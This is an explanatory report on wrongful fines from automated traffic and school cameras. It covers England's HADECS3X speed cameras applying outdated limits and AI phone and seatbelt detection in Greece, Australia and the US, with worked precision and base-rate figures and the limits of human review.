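National Highways announced the fault and a repair together in its press release *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), promising a "data check" that would prevent further wrongful prosecutions. Lightwood told Parliament that the Home Office had approved a solution. Ames reported in *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026) that it was still not in place ten months later.

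Meanwhile, National Highways and the Home Office tested the cameras together and found a possible second fault, also from the upgrade that began in 2019. National Highways used modelling to estimate that the circumstances that could trigger it had a probability of no more than 0.1 per cent, and the government knew of no real case. The risk is hard to judge because the estimate is for circumstances on the road, which need not lead to a wrong activation. If one activation in a thousand were wrong, that would be 6,000 in 6 million, more than twice the count for the first fault.

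The Home Office revoked the system's type approval after deciding that it could not get the problems solved to its satisfaction in a reasonable time. Justin Madders, the roads minister, announced the revocation to Parliament on 17 November 2026. He said ministers would not accept even "a hypothetical risk" that some drivers could face incorrect prosecution, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026).

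According to Auto Express, the police can't use the cameras' photographs to prosecute without type approval. National Highways bought the system on condition that it kept its approval, and is now ending the enforcement contract with Verra Mobility. In the meantime, it has arranged more patrols and is using CCTV and number-plate cameras at the affected sites. The signs still show variable limits.

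Press accounts differ on what share of the cameras this removes. Auto Express describes the 154 faulty units as part of a fleet of 400 HADECS3X cameras and says that the rest remain in operation. Ames believes that the fault affected every HADECS3X camera. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* quotes Jenoptik, a rival manufacturer, as saying that the error concerned only one variant of camera, which fits Ames's version better. So does the revocation, since the Home Office withdrew approval from the whole system and 154 cameras stopped enforcing. If he is right, the other 246 would be different models. Ames adds that HADECS3X cameras can also catch drivers who use a lane closed by a red X, so the loss of enforcement may extend beyond speeding.

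HADECS3X had type approval throughout the years it produced the wrong activations. The approval made its evidence easier to use in court but did not ensure that the camera enforced the limit shown on the sign. The Home Office was already reviewing the approval standard when the news broke. In November 2025, Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that officials were working on the review with manufacturers and scientists and would finish "as soon as practicable" (*Roads*, 2025). A useful standard for cameras on variable-limit roads would test the camera together with the system that supplies the limit.

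### A correct speed and the wrong limit

No published account suggests that HADECS3X measured speeds wrongly. For example, the camera compared a reading of 55 mph with an outdated limit of 40 mph when the sign showed 60. This differs from a sensor error, in which the device reads 65 mph for a car doing 55.

A technician finds sensor errors by checking the device against a trusted instrument, but that check would have found nothing wrong with a HADECS3X camera. National Highways sends its camera data to the police, who examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute, and Westall notes that they rely on the integrity of that data. The evidence would have shown them the right car and the right speed but the wrong limit, so they would have needed a separate record of the sign to notice the mistake. Drivers could be misled too, because someone who remembers driving at 55 and receives a notice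 for driving at 55 in a 40 zone may well conclude that they misread the sign.

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in a similar way when it averaged genuine income records over periods in which people had earned unevenly.

An ordinary device defect can do as much damage with far fewer machines. In Ireland, faults in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, about as many as the 154 English cameras produced, according to Cunningham's *C&AG* (2026), an article on the state auditor's findings. The Irish drivers were not necessarily all innocent, since a defective camera can also photograph people who are speeding.

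South Australia's police also failed to turn a rule into a working procedure, in this case a rule about their own conduct. A new requirement obliged them to test each mobile camera at a particular time before use, and they had not done so. They believed that the recorded speeds and the speed limits were correct, but they withdrew 8,383 unpaid fines and dropped 13 court cases, at a cost of 4.7 million Australian dollars, Tiền Phong reports. More than 70,000 people who had already paid got no refund.

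### Catching the wrong rule in time

Publishing the specification would let outsiders check it for errors. If National Highways had published that the camera applies each new limit after 17.33 seconds, an engineer or a defence lawyer could have asked what happens when the limit goes up. The programmers' experiment also provides some evidence that a written specification reduces disagreement. However, drivers who know the exact tolerance can drive right up to it. An agency could publish how the program chooses the limit and keep the tolerance secret, but anyone wanting to challenge a borderline fine would need the tolerance too.

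Test cases are cheaper and need no publicity. The drop in the speed limit from 60 to 40 and back is a simple test case. A tester could have a computer generate thousands of similar sequences and check that the program never flags a car that is within the limit on the sign. Such random tests are good at finding combinations that a designer didn't think of, such as two limit changes within one delay.

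Some researchers want to go further and prove that the code follows the law. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that is suited to such proofs. Tax rules are a good candidate because their inputs are figures on a form. A proof would help less with a speed camera. It could establish that the program correctly compares a speed with a limit, but the program would still flag the wrong drivers if another system supplied the limit 17 seconds late.

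If the sign and the camera both log the limit with synchronised clocks, a program can catch a late limit by comparing the two logs for every flag before it reaches the police. National Highways presumably did something like this in 2025 to identify wrong activations as far back as 2021. If so, it could have run the same comparison every week from the start, without needing a motorist's dashcam footage to direct its search. Each penalty file should also include both logs, so that an officer or a court can see which limit the camera applied.

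Even a good log records only the limit that the system sent to the sign, so it would not show whether the sign had failed to display it. The surest check is an image of the sign at the moment when the driver could read it, which is roughly what the dashcam provided. A second camera facing the sign could take one for each flag. Where that is too expensive, the agency could discard every flag that falls within, say, 30 seconds of a change of limit. Some speeding drivers would go unpunished, but probably far fewer than the tens of thousands whose courses the police cancelled.

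## How machines misread behaviour, and what an error rate means

The English motorway cameras measured speed correctly but compared it with the wrong limit. Software that checks for phones and seatbelts has to interpret a photograph of someone behind a windscreen, which is less certain than measuring speed. Two people looking at the same photograph may disagree about what the driver is holding.

### From photograph to flag

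A detection camera in New South Wales consists of several cameras with an infrared flash, according to the NSW Government's *View a camera image of your offence*. The software first has to find the driver in the images. In early 2025, researchers at the Auburn University Transportation Research Institute tested camera trailers made by Acusensus on roads in Alabama. In one comparison of trucks and other commercial vehicles, the software found no driver in 33 per cent of vehicles in clear conditions and 77 per cent in snow. It can hardly flag a driver it hasn't found, so most of the vehicles photographed in snow presumably passed unchecked.

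Once the software finds a driver, it searches that part of the picture for objects relevant to the rule, such as a phone near the hand, ear or lap, or a strap across the chest. This step is called object detection. Engineers give a program many thousands of photographs that people have labelled and adjust it until its answers mostly match the labels, rather than writing it a description of a phone. The program therefore responds to any pattern that separated the offences from the rest in those photographs, such as a dark rectangle in a raised hand.

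The program gives each image a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. A high score means the image closely resembles the labelled offences. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of an offence, although people often read it that way. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.7, and the program flags every image that scores at least that much.

Somebody also has to decide what the labels mean. The guide that Acusensus wrote for the staff who reviewed the Alabama images makes fine distinctions. A phone lying on the driver's lap counts as an offence even if nobody is touching it, but a driver may touch a phone in a mounting fixed to the vehicle. A phone in a pouch strapped to the driver's arm is an offence if the pouch is transparent but not if it is opaque, provided that no hand is touching it. Software that recognises every phone perfectly would still flag some of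 these drivers wrongly, because the offence also depends on the mounting or the pouch.

### Glare, dark shirts and sunglasses cases

The same poor image can cause opposite errors in phone and seatbelt checks. If glare hides a phone, the system misses the offence (a false negative). A seatbelt check flags drivers when it detects no belt, so glare that hides the belt makes a belted driver look unbelted (a false positive). Greek police officials blamed dark clothing, reflections and scarves for false seatbelt flags in their pilot, according to the newspaper To Vima. Infrared images probably make seatbelt checks harder, since they usually have no colour and a black strap barely stands out against a black shirt.

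In one Greek case, the software flagged a front-seat passenger for not wearing a seatbelt when the seat was empty. It had presumably mistaken a headrest or a shadow for a person, then correctly detected that the seatbelt was not being worn.

Phone-detection software can mistake small objects and gestures for phone use. The Greek software mistook vaping devices for phones and flagged drivers scratching their heads. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* also lists changing gear as a cause of false flags. A driver's fingers cover much of a phone, so the software may rely heavily on the position of the hand, which would explain why it sometimes detects a phone in an empty hand. In South Australia, Ben Digance received a fine with a photograph showing his fingers together as if around a phone. No phone is visible, according to The Nightly's *Mobile phone detection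 cameras slammed as drivers in NSW and SA rally*.

A driver in New South Wales had his fine dropped after he sent the authorities photographs of the sunglasses case he had been holding. Varcoe, who reports this in *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (2026), heard about it from a colleague, the driver's sibling. If anyone checked the image, they missed the mistake too.

Other errors occur when the camera misses relevant context. The Greek system could flag a driver for passing a red light when a police officer was waving the traffic through. Stavros Konstantinidis, a transport expert quoted in To Vima, said that cameras detect speeding and red-light offences more accurately than offences inside the vehicle, because detecting seat belts and phones depends on shadows, colours and camera angles. That is plausible, but a camera that correctly detects a car passing a red light can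 still flag a driver who was following an officer's signal.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more images, including more real offences and more innocent drivers. Raising it does the reverse. The table uses invented figures for one program watching 1,000,000 vehicles, of which 5,000 are in breach:

| Threshold | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | Innocent drivers flagged |
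|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,750 | 250 | 49,750 |
| Middle | 4,250 | 750 | 9,950 |
| High | 3,000 | 2,000 | 995 |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one spares about 49,000 innocent drivers a flag and lets another 1,750 offenders go. The better choice depends mostly on what happens after the flag. If trained staff check each image before anyone is fined, a false flag takes a few seconds of their time, and a low threshold makes sense. If the software sends the fine itself, an innocent driver is fined for every false flag.

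The Auburn researchers likewise write that an operator could adjust their trailers' software to catch more offences, but this would create more review work, and the best setting depends on the use. For real-time ticketing, they write, the goal is to minimise false positives. If an agency removes its reviewers to save money but leaves the setting unchanged, false positives that reviewers would have caught can become tickets.

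### Precision and the base rate

Two ratios help to make sense of these counts. The base rate is the share of all vehicles observed that really are in breach, and precision is the share of flags that are correct:

base rate = vehicles in breach ÷ all vehicles observed

precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

Of the 1,000,000 drivers, 5,000 commit a breach, a base rate of 0.5 per cent. At the low threshold, the software correctly flags 95 per cent of these offenders, or 4,750 drivers. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 995,000 innocent drivers, or 49,750. This means 4,750 of its 54,500 flags are correct, a precision of about 9 per cent. About ten out of eleven flagged drivers have done nothing wrong, even though the software classifies 95 per cent of both groups correctly.

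Innocent drivers outnumber offenders by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among the innocent can produce far more false flags than there are correct flags of offenders.

Suppose the software still catches 95 per cent of breaches but flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent drivers. False flags fall to 995 and precision rises to about 83 per cent. Achieving this would take better software or clearer pictures. Changing the threshold of the program in the table isn't enough, because at the setting that produces 995 false flags, it misses 2,000 breaches.

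"95 per cent accuracy" can describe either program if it means the share of breaches caught. In technical use, accuracy usually means the share of all cases that the software classifies correctly. The low-threshold program correctly flags 4,750 drivers and correctly ignores 945,250, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. But a camera that never flagged anyone would score 99.5 per cent, because it would correctly ignore all 995,000 innocent drivers. Precision of 95 per cent would mean that 19 in 20 flags were correct. SUPCON's claim of more than 95 per cent accuracy for its Hangzhou robots could refer to any of these three measures.

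Software can also be much less precise on the road than in the laboratory. If half the images in a test collection show offences, the low-threshold program has a precision of 95 per cent on that collection, against 9 per cent on the road. Collections for training and testing usually contain a far higher share of offences than road traffic does, because engineers need examples. The Auburn presentation cites an academic study with a precision of about 96 per cent for seatbelt violations, but on Alabama's roads the figure was between 26 and 50 per cent. Different software, vehicles and cameras may explain part of the gap, but a lower base rate alone would have been enough to produce a large one.

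The Alabama data contain an unusually clean example of the base rate at work:

| Phone checks in Alabama, 2025 | Commercial vehicles | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles detected | 319,021 | 340,063 |
| Flags | 30,505 | 50,795 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 9,686 | 30,030 |
| Confirmed offences as a share of vehicles | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Precision | 32% | 59% |

The software's precision was almost twice as high for cars as for trucks, mainly because a larger share of car drivers were on the phone. Among drivers without a confirmed offence, it flagged 6.7 per cent in both groups. The match may be partly luck, as the researchers changed the software's settings between deployments, and the drivers without a confirmed offence include some whose phones the software missed. Even so, these counts are no evidence that the software struggles to tell when a truck driver is innocent, which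 is what someone would conclude from the precision figures alone.

Base rates also change over time, and a successful programme lowers them. In Victoria, the government's road safety website reports that the share of road users breaking phone and seatbelt laws fell from 0.69 per cent in July to September 2023 to 0.47 per cent two years later, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office. With the low-threshold program from the table, that fall alone would cut precision from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent. Reviewers would see a growing proportion of innocent drivers among those flagged and might well think the software had got worse.

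### The Greek pilot

Greece's pilot cameras began operating around the turn of 2026, and their error rate made headlines that spring. The reported figures came from one traffic police unit in the Athens region. Between early April and mid-May, the cameras recorded about 13,000 apparent violations there. Officers had reviewed around 5,500 of them and upheld about 400.

The 5,100 rejections out of 5,500 cases had two unrelated causes, but participants on the Greek television programme *Koinonia Ora MEGA* attributed them all to misinterpreted images and driving situations. To Vima reported that 90 to 95 per cent of recorded violations had turned out to be incorrect. That range matches the 93 per cent rejection rate but doesn't separate the two causes.

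About 3,800 were speeding cases in which the system had calculated an average speed between two camera points. Officials dropped all of them, arguing that Greek law has no clear basis for penalising drivers this way. The reports give no evidence on whether the software calculated the speeds correctly. The authorities' mistake was either to program the law incorrectly or to switch on average-speed enforcement before the law allowed it.

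The evidence of misread behaviour comes from the other 1,300 or so cases, which concerned phones, seatbelts and similar offences. In these, officers looked at the images and disagreed with the software.

Without the average-speed cases, 1,700 reviewed flags remain. If all 400 upheld cases were for the same kinds of offence as the 1,300 rejected ones, the precision for those offences was 400 ÷ 1,700, or about 24 per cent. The published accounts don't break down the 400, and this figure is probably too high, because some of them may be red-light offences, which the cameras also detect and which should be easier to identify. If half the upheld cases were for red lights and every rejected case was for a phone or seat belt, the precision for phones and seat belts would be 200 ÷ 1,500, or about 13 per cent.

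Some of the 1,300 may also have been real offences that the pictures were too poor to prove, in which case the software is slightly more accurate than it appears.

Carscoops explains the difference between the two batches well, but it calculates its 3 per cent approval rate by dividing 400 by all 13,000 flags. This treats the 7,500 flags nobody had yet looked at as rejected. Its headline says the cameras "fined" empty seats, but To Vima reports that officers have to check the images before penalty notices go out. Carscoops warns that all these numbers come from a leak, not from official police sources.

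The ministry responsible gave a much more favourable figure. From late March to late May, the authorities confirmed 2,453 fines, drivers objected to 420 of them, and the state accepted 52 objections, which is 12 per cent of the objections and 2 per cent of the fines. Most of the accepted objections concerned medical emergencies, in which the camera may have correctly identified what the driver did. These figures cover only the cases left after officers had rejected the bad flags, so they can't be used to judge how reliable the software was before that review.

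### Flags and fines in Australia

A precision of 24 per cent would not be unusual. The longer-established Australian programmes turn far fewer of their flags into fines:

| | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 | Queensland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | 31.4 million vehicles | 208.4 million assessments |
| Flags per 1,000 | 147 | 13 |
| Cases that reached the police or revenue office, per 1,000 | 7 | 0.7 |
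| Fines per 1,000 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Fines as a share of flags | 4% | 4% |

In Victoria the software flagged roughly one image for every seven vehicles, and staff of the contractor Jenoptik rejected about 95 per cent of the flagged images. The state's auditors still concluded that the process for verifying images and issuing fines was working as intended, because the system is designed to allow for many false flags. The television programme's method would have given Victoria an error rate of 96 per cent.

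The 4 per cent is not quite the software's precision in either state, because reviewers also reject images that are merely unclear.

The two states' flag rates are hard to compare because Queensland counts assessments, not vehicles. That probably explains some of the elevenfold difference, but hardly all of it. Queensland's drivers may break these rules less often near the cameras, its reviewers may be stricter, or its software may use a higher threshold and miss more offences. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because neither state's table includes the number of offences the software missed.

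Figures on withdrawn fines cover only cases in which people had already checked the images. McCowen (2026) reports in *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines* that New South Wales withdrew 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5 per cent of the total, and attributes the withdrawals to incorrect flags. But the state also lets drivers ask for a review because of special circumstances, so some drivers whose fines were withdrawn may have been holding a phone.

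McCowen also reports that 15 per cent of the 85,328 seatbelt offences "detected by the AI" within a year of July 2024 were inaccurate. He gives no source for either figure, and the meaning of the error rate depends on what the 85,328 are. If they are cases the software flagged, its precision was 85 per cent, which would be remarkably good compared with Victoria or Alabama. If they are fines, nearly 13,000 of them were wrong.

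According to 4X4 Australia's *Heavy handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*, Western Australia issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines from 8 October 2025 to 17 April 2026. Drivers challenged 3,381 of them, and the transport department withdrew 2,043, or 60 per cent of those challenged and just under 4 per cent of all fines issued.

AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, took the lower figure as evidence that "the vast majority of fines are accurate". But nobody reviewed the roughly 50,000 fines that went unchallenged. Many of those drivers were surely unbelted or had an unbelted passenger, but others may have paid because a challenge seemed like too much trouble.

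The 60 per cent doesn't apply to people who didn't object either, because people with a good case are more likely to object. The 4 per cent isn't a safe minimum for misdetection, because the state waived some fines for drivers who had collected several in one day. The true share of wrong fines could be higher or lower than 4 per cent.

### Two acquittals

Court cases test a single image more thoroughly than any review does. In a case that became public in May 2026, a New South Wales court dismissed a driver's 410-dollar fine, which was based on a camera photograph taken on the Pacific Motorway in June 2025. Cardinal (2026), in *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court*, relies on the account of the driver's lawyer, Avinash Singh. The judge accepted that the prosecution could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was touching his phone. McCowen adds that the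 phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel, and that Singh's winning argument included the point that touching a mounted phone would not have been an offence.

The software had found a real phone close to a driver's hand, which is roughly what its makers trained it to find, though the headline called it "unreliable". It failed to determine whether a finger was touching the screen and how the cradle affected the case legally. According to Singh, the photographs showed that his client wasn't touching the phone. If so, a person should have stopped the case long before it reached a judge.

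In an earlier Queensland case, the dispute was over what the driver was holding. The photograph showed Konrad Gallaher, a Gold Coast driver, holding what looked like an iPhone. *Motorist wins court challenge over mobile phone infringement* (QLS Proctor, 2022) reports that he represented himself and argued that it was a portable music player, and that a magistrate found him not guilty in November 2022. The judgment, *Department of Transport and Main Roads v Konrad Gordon Gallaher* (Magistrates Court of Queensland, 2022), dealt with the meaning of "mobile phone". Better image recognition would not have helped much, because some music players look just like phones. In Victoria the argument would probably have failed, because the ban there also covers media players.

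### How potential offences become offences

In March 2026 the West Midlands Combined Authority, a regional body in England, put one Acusensus trailer outside a fire station in Birmingham and another in Wolverhampton. They operated from 19 to 31 March, and nobody received a fine. Musa (2026), in *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences*, gives the results that the authority published in October:

| Potential offences | Birmingham | Wolverhampton |
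|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | 11,144 | 6,081 |
| Phone | 1,163 | 757 |

These are potential offences, as Musa writes in the article's first sentence, but the headline leaves out "potential". London Loves Business' *AI traffic cameras record 19,000 offences detected in just two weeks* also omits it from the headline and explains further down that the figures don't represent confirmed violations. Luck's *Motorists urged to belt up and switch off* uses "driving violations" in the headline and opening, and "potential" only beside the individual counts. Richard Parker, the region's mayor, called the number of people risking their lives "frankly shocking", which treats every flag as an actual offence.

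Human operators checked a sample of 8,024 images to confirm the technology's accuracy, but none of the three reports gives the result, which would help show how many of the 19,000 reported cases were real. If the 19,000 are unreviewed flags, and the software was as precise as in Alabama, where its precision ranged from 26 to 59 per cent across offences and settings, then between about 5,000 and 11,000 would be real. Both assumptions are shaky, because the manufacturer may have improved its software and Britain has different roads and drivers. Even 5,000 people without a seatbelt in two weeks at two sites would be a lot, so the mayor might be right to worry, but he can't know that from the published number.

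The reports also don't give the number of vehicles that passed the trailers, so the offence rate can't be calculated. The authority says that about 2,000 motorists a year in the West Midlands receive a fine and penalty points for using a phone. The trial produced 1,920 phone flags in 13 days, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only the annual one counts confirmed cases.

Luck's and Musa's counts differ slightly. Luck gives 11,045 and 6,030 seatbelt flags for the two sites, 150 fewer than Musa. Her figures total 18,995, which fits the "almost 19,000" in the coverage, while Musa's total 19,145. The difference matters little compared with the missing result of the check.

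### The missing counts

None of the agencies operating these phone and seatbelt cameras appears to have published how many offences the software misses. When the software overlooks a phone, there is no rejected picture to count. In New York, by contrast, auditors could count the speed-camera pictures that were rejected. The cameras' contractor rejected more than 40 per cent of their pictures in 2023 before a city analyst saw them, and the audit criticised the city for not dealing with covered or obscured number plates, according to Streetsblog's *Audit DOT cameras miss millions of speeding drivers* (2024).

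The Auburn researchers found a way round this. They noted that road data alone could not show how many offences the software had missed, so they staged some at a test track. Two commercial vehicles and four others drove past a trailer by day and by night, at 45 to 75 miles an hour, with drivers who pretended to use phones or left their belts off. The software flagged these shares of the staged offences, before any human review:

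| Staged offence | Commercial vehicles | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use | 70.1% of 288 | 83.5% of 352 |
| Seatbelt off or worn wrongly | 81.9% of 592 | 91.2% of 673 |

The system missed about one phone in six in cars and three in ten in trucks. Its miss rates on real roads may be higher or lower. The test drivers knew what they were there to do, and someone texting below the window on a motorway is probably harder to photograph. The test also used only six vehicles, which can't represent the variety of windscreens on the road.

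The agencies also don't seem to publish error rates for different groups of people. Dark clothing and scarves, both on the Greek list of causes, are more common among some drivers than others, and a belt sits differently on a short or pregnant driver. The Auburn plan varied the drivers' shirt colours, but the overall rates combine the results for all colours. An agency could have a low average error rate while one group of belted drivers received most of the false flags.

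A sound test would draw a random sample from all passing vehicles, including those the software ignores, and have independent reviewers label the images without knowing which ones it had flagged. The sample would need to be large because missed offenders are rare. In the low-threshold example, the 945,500 unflagged vehicles include 250 offenders, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged vehicles would contain only two or three. Reviewers could look harder at images that scored just below the threshold, where most misses should be, and use staged drives to find those that scored far below it. The agency would then publish the numbers of correct flags, false flags, misses and correct non-flags, separately for phones and belts, for day and night, and for any group whose clothing or build might affect accuracy. It should also have someone re-examine a random sample of issued fines, whether or not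 the drivers objected.

Agencies already do some accuracy checks in private. Queensland's transport department audits the software every week to see whether its results match human assessments, but the Queensland Audit Office doesn't report what those audits found. Victoria assesses Jenoptik on 21 performance indicators, including how accurately it finds potential offences. For some indicators, the state relies on Jenoptik's figures without verifying them.

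Privacy law also limits the testing. Victoria must delete an image within 24 hours if the software finds no offence in it. If the state or Jenoptik needs the image for monitoring, they may keep it for six months. The auditors found that the department had kept some images longer than that while it assessed the software's accuracy. Six months should be enough to label a sample, if the department selects it on the day the images are taken and records the results without the images.

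The results would also go out of date quickly. On one of the Alabama trailers, seatbelt precision for cars rose from 35 to 50 per cent in April 2025 after Acusensus updated the software, although a change of site may have contributed. A published error rate should therefore come with the software version and the threshold, and the agency should repeat the test when either changes.

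## What a human check catches and misses

In Victoria, the contractor's staff rejected about 95 per cent of the images the phone and seatbelt software had flagged. In New York, city staff were supposed to look at every case from the cameras on buses, but about 3,800 wrong tickets still went out in 2024. The results differed partly because a photograph usually shows whether a driver is holding something like a phone, but may not show whether parking is legal at that kerb or whether the city has started issuing fines on that route.

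### What a reviewer needs

To correct a machine, a reviewer needs information that is independent of the machine's conclusion. A photograph is enough to show that the software mistook a sunglasses case for a phone. But if the software applied the wrong rule to a clear photograph, as HADECS3X did with outdated speed limits, the reviewer needs a separate record of the rule.

The reviewer also needs enough time to look, and the authority to reject a flag in a way that actually stops the penalty.

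Even then, reviewers need a reason to disagree with the machine. Making rejection the default can give them one. NYC DOT's *Speed Camera FAQ* says the city's trained staff reject cases "unless they know without a doubt exactly which vehicle was speeding". Money can give reviewers a reason to agree with the machine. In Rockland County, New York, the company BusPatrol receives 55 per cent of the revenue from its school-bus cameras, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Nearly 90 Percent Of Contested BusPatrol Tickets Were Dismissed in 2024*. The sheriff's office reviews the tickets, so the company doesn't have the final say, but the county also earns money from them because it keeps the other 45 per cent.

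### The New York bus cameras

New York's transit authority, the MTA, uses cameras from Hayden AI behind the windshields of its buses. In 2024 the system made two different mistakes on the M79 and Bx35 routes, as NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports. On the M79 route, its settings did not account for legal parking zones that interrupt the bus lane, so more than 870 legally parked vehicles got tickets. Both routes were also still in a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings. This second mistake produced about 3,000 tickets, according to *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025).

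A reviewer checking one of the 870 cases would have watched a video of a car standing at the kerb and found that the number plate was correct. If the video didn't show a parking sign or the end of the lane marking, the reviewer had to rely on the system's map to tell whether the car was in a bus lane. The map was wrong, and watching the video for longer wouldn't have revealed the error.

In at least one case, though, the photograph apparently showed the mistake, so a careful reviewer could have rejected the ticket without a map. Johnatan Cuji said the photograph on his ticket clearly showed his car before the line where the bus lane began, and NBC New York agreed that it showed him in a legal zone.

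The warning-period tickets are a clearer example of missing information. Many of those drivers probably were blocking the bus lane, so a reviewer could have judged the video correctly and still approved a wrong ticket. To catch the error, the reviewer needed to know when fines began. A program could also have prevented it by blocking fines for offences before that date.

Another clue was visible only to someone looking at many cases together. George Han, a dermatologist on the Upper East Side, received about a dozen tickets for parking in legal spots, three of them in one day. A reviewer who saw these one at a time among thousands of others would have had no reason to connect them, but a weekly map of tickets would have shown a cluster at the same stretch of kerb. Han tried to contest his tickets in court with little success, and the letters of apology came only after a local television station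 covered his story.

Hayden AI's Charley Territo told Rose that the problems were "really a configuration issue" and had nothing to do with the AI. That is a fair description of the image recognition, which seems to have found the cars correctly, but the tickets came from the whole system, including its map and calendar.

The city's transport department declined to say how its reviewers missed the errors, and heise online's *Public transport AI in New York incorrectly shows hundreds of parking violations* notes that this question remains unanswered. The reviewers may have watched the videos and approved them, or clicked through without watching. Better information would fix the problem only if reviewers watch the videos.

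The MTA cancelled the tickets and promised refunds. The 3,800 errors were about 0.7 per cent of the 530,000 violations the bus cameras had produced since 2019. The programme has continued to grow, and covered 76 routes by October 2026, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*.

### Alameda and the school buses

AC Transit, which runs buses in Alameda and Oakland, California, put Hayden AI cameras on 100 of them to catch drivers who stop at bus stops. Fines of $110 began in October 2024, as its *Automated Camera Bus Stop Enforcement Warnings Start August 7* had announced. The agency says trained law enforcement personnel review a ten-second video before deciding on each ticket.

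Parents at a preschool in Alameda nevertheless received tickets for parking in legal spaces, according to Alameda Post's *AC Transit AI Cameras Issue Tickets Mistakenly*. Jonathan Quamina said he had twice parked two car-lengths from the bus stop. At least five other parents received warnings or tickets, one of them for a car nearly a block away. Jean Chen, who wrote the article, got a ticket for parking at a meter next to a bus stop. She admits the small, grainy photograph made her car appear to be in the red zone. Her credit card statement proved she had paid for the meter, and she photographed the space again with a light pole as a reference point.

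The reviewer probably had neither the payment record nor a measured position for the light pole. Chen spent an hour and a half assembling her evidence and delivering it to Oakland. Drivers had 14 days from the date on the notice to object, and Quamina's notice arrived with seven days left. AC Transit did not tell the newspaper how many drivers it had wrongly ticketed, so these cases don't provide an error rate.

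A Los Angeles couple contesting a $293 bus-lane ticket say their dashcam shows that they were turning into a garage and never parked (Silva, 2026, *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*). If they are right, a short video from the bus might show only a slow car in the lane, and the reviewer would need the seconds before or after it to see the turn.

Adding more reviewers helps little if they all look at the same footage. In Buffalo, New York, BusPatrol says it reviews each school-bus incident three times before the city does its own review, according to WKBW's *Buffalo school bus stop-arm cameras boost safety*. If each of the four reviewers caught 80 per cent of wrong flags and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.16 per cent of wrong flags would get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the footage doesn't show what is wrong, all four reviewers will miss it.

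School bus cameras in Pittsburgh produced errors of this kind. Drivers received tickets for passing buses parked at the kerb outside schools, where the warning lights came on each time a pupil boarded. The footage presumably showed the offence, a car passing an extended stop arm. WPXI's *Pittsburgh Public Schools responds to report of bus camera ticketing issues* reports that the school district then reviewed its practices, found "unnecessary citations" and told bus drivers not to use the red lights for kerbside stops at some of its schools. The tickets may have been lawful, since drivers must stop for the red lights, but a reviewer would have needed the district's rules for each school to know that the lights shouldn't have been on.

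### How many seconds each case gets

New York's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together produce more than 40,000 violations a day, and the city says a person reviews every one. The number of reviewers this takes is:

reviewers on duty = cases per day × seconds per case ÷ (3,600 × hours of reviewing per person)

If each person can review for six hours a day, the 40,000 cases require roughly these numbers:

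| Seconds per case | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 | 19 |
| 30 | 333 | 56 |
| 120 | 1,333 | 222 |

The city would need 40 per cent more staff if they each work five days a week, because the cameras also run at weekends. The real workload is even larger, because the 40,000 violations include only those the city issued, and reviewers also had to look at the ones they rejected.

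A reviewer can see in ten seconds that a plate belongs to the right car. Looking up the parking rules for one side of one block could easily take two minutes, which would require more than ten times as many reviewers. The department declined to tell NBC New York how many reviewers it employs. With that number, anyone could calculate how much time reviewers have for each case. Fifty reviewers would have 27 seconds per case.

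Automation can quickly increase this workload. AC Transit's earlier cameras recorded a possible violation only when the bus driver pressed a button. According to Streetsblog SF's *AC Transit Board Approves Automated Bus Stop Enforcement Program* (2023), about 4 per cent of the flagged images led to citations, and the Alameda County Sheriff's office issued 568 citations in 2022. Those figures imply about 14,200 flags a year, or 39 a day. In a test on two buses, Hayden AI's software found about ten potential violations per bus per day. At that rate, 100 buses would produce about 1,000 a day, roughly 25 times as many as drivers flagged.

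Even so, reviewing 1,000 cases at 30 seconds each takes only a little over eight hours. If the sheriff's office assigned two people to the work, lack of time does not obviously explain the Alameda errors. Bus drivers raised the flags here, so the 4 per cent figure also shows that reviewers reject many flags raised by people.

### A gun alert that stayed alive after its cancellation

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a system that searches images from the county's school cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed.

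People checked the alert twice, with opposite results. Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and forwarded it within seconds. A company spokesperson said it closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m. By 7.06 two school safety officials and a police official had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

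CBS News instead reports that the cancellation came after the officers had confirmed there was no weapon. The official timeline is more credible on this point because Maryland's Inspector General for Education also found that the cancellation came first.

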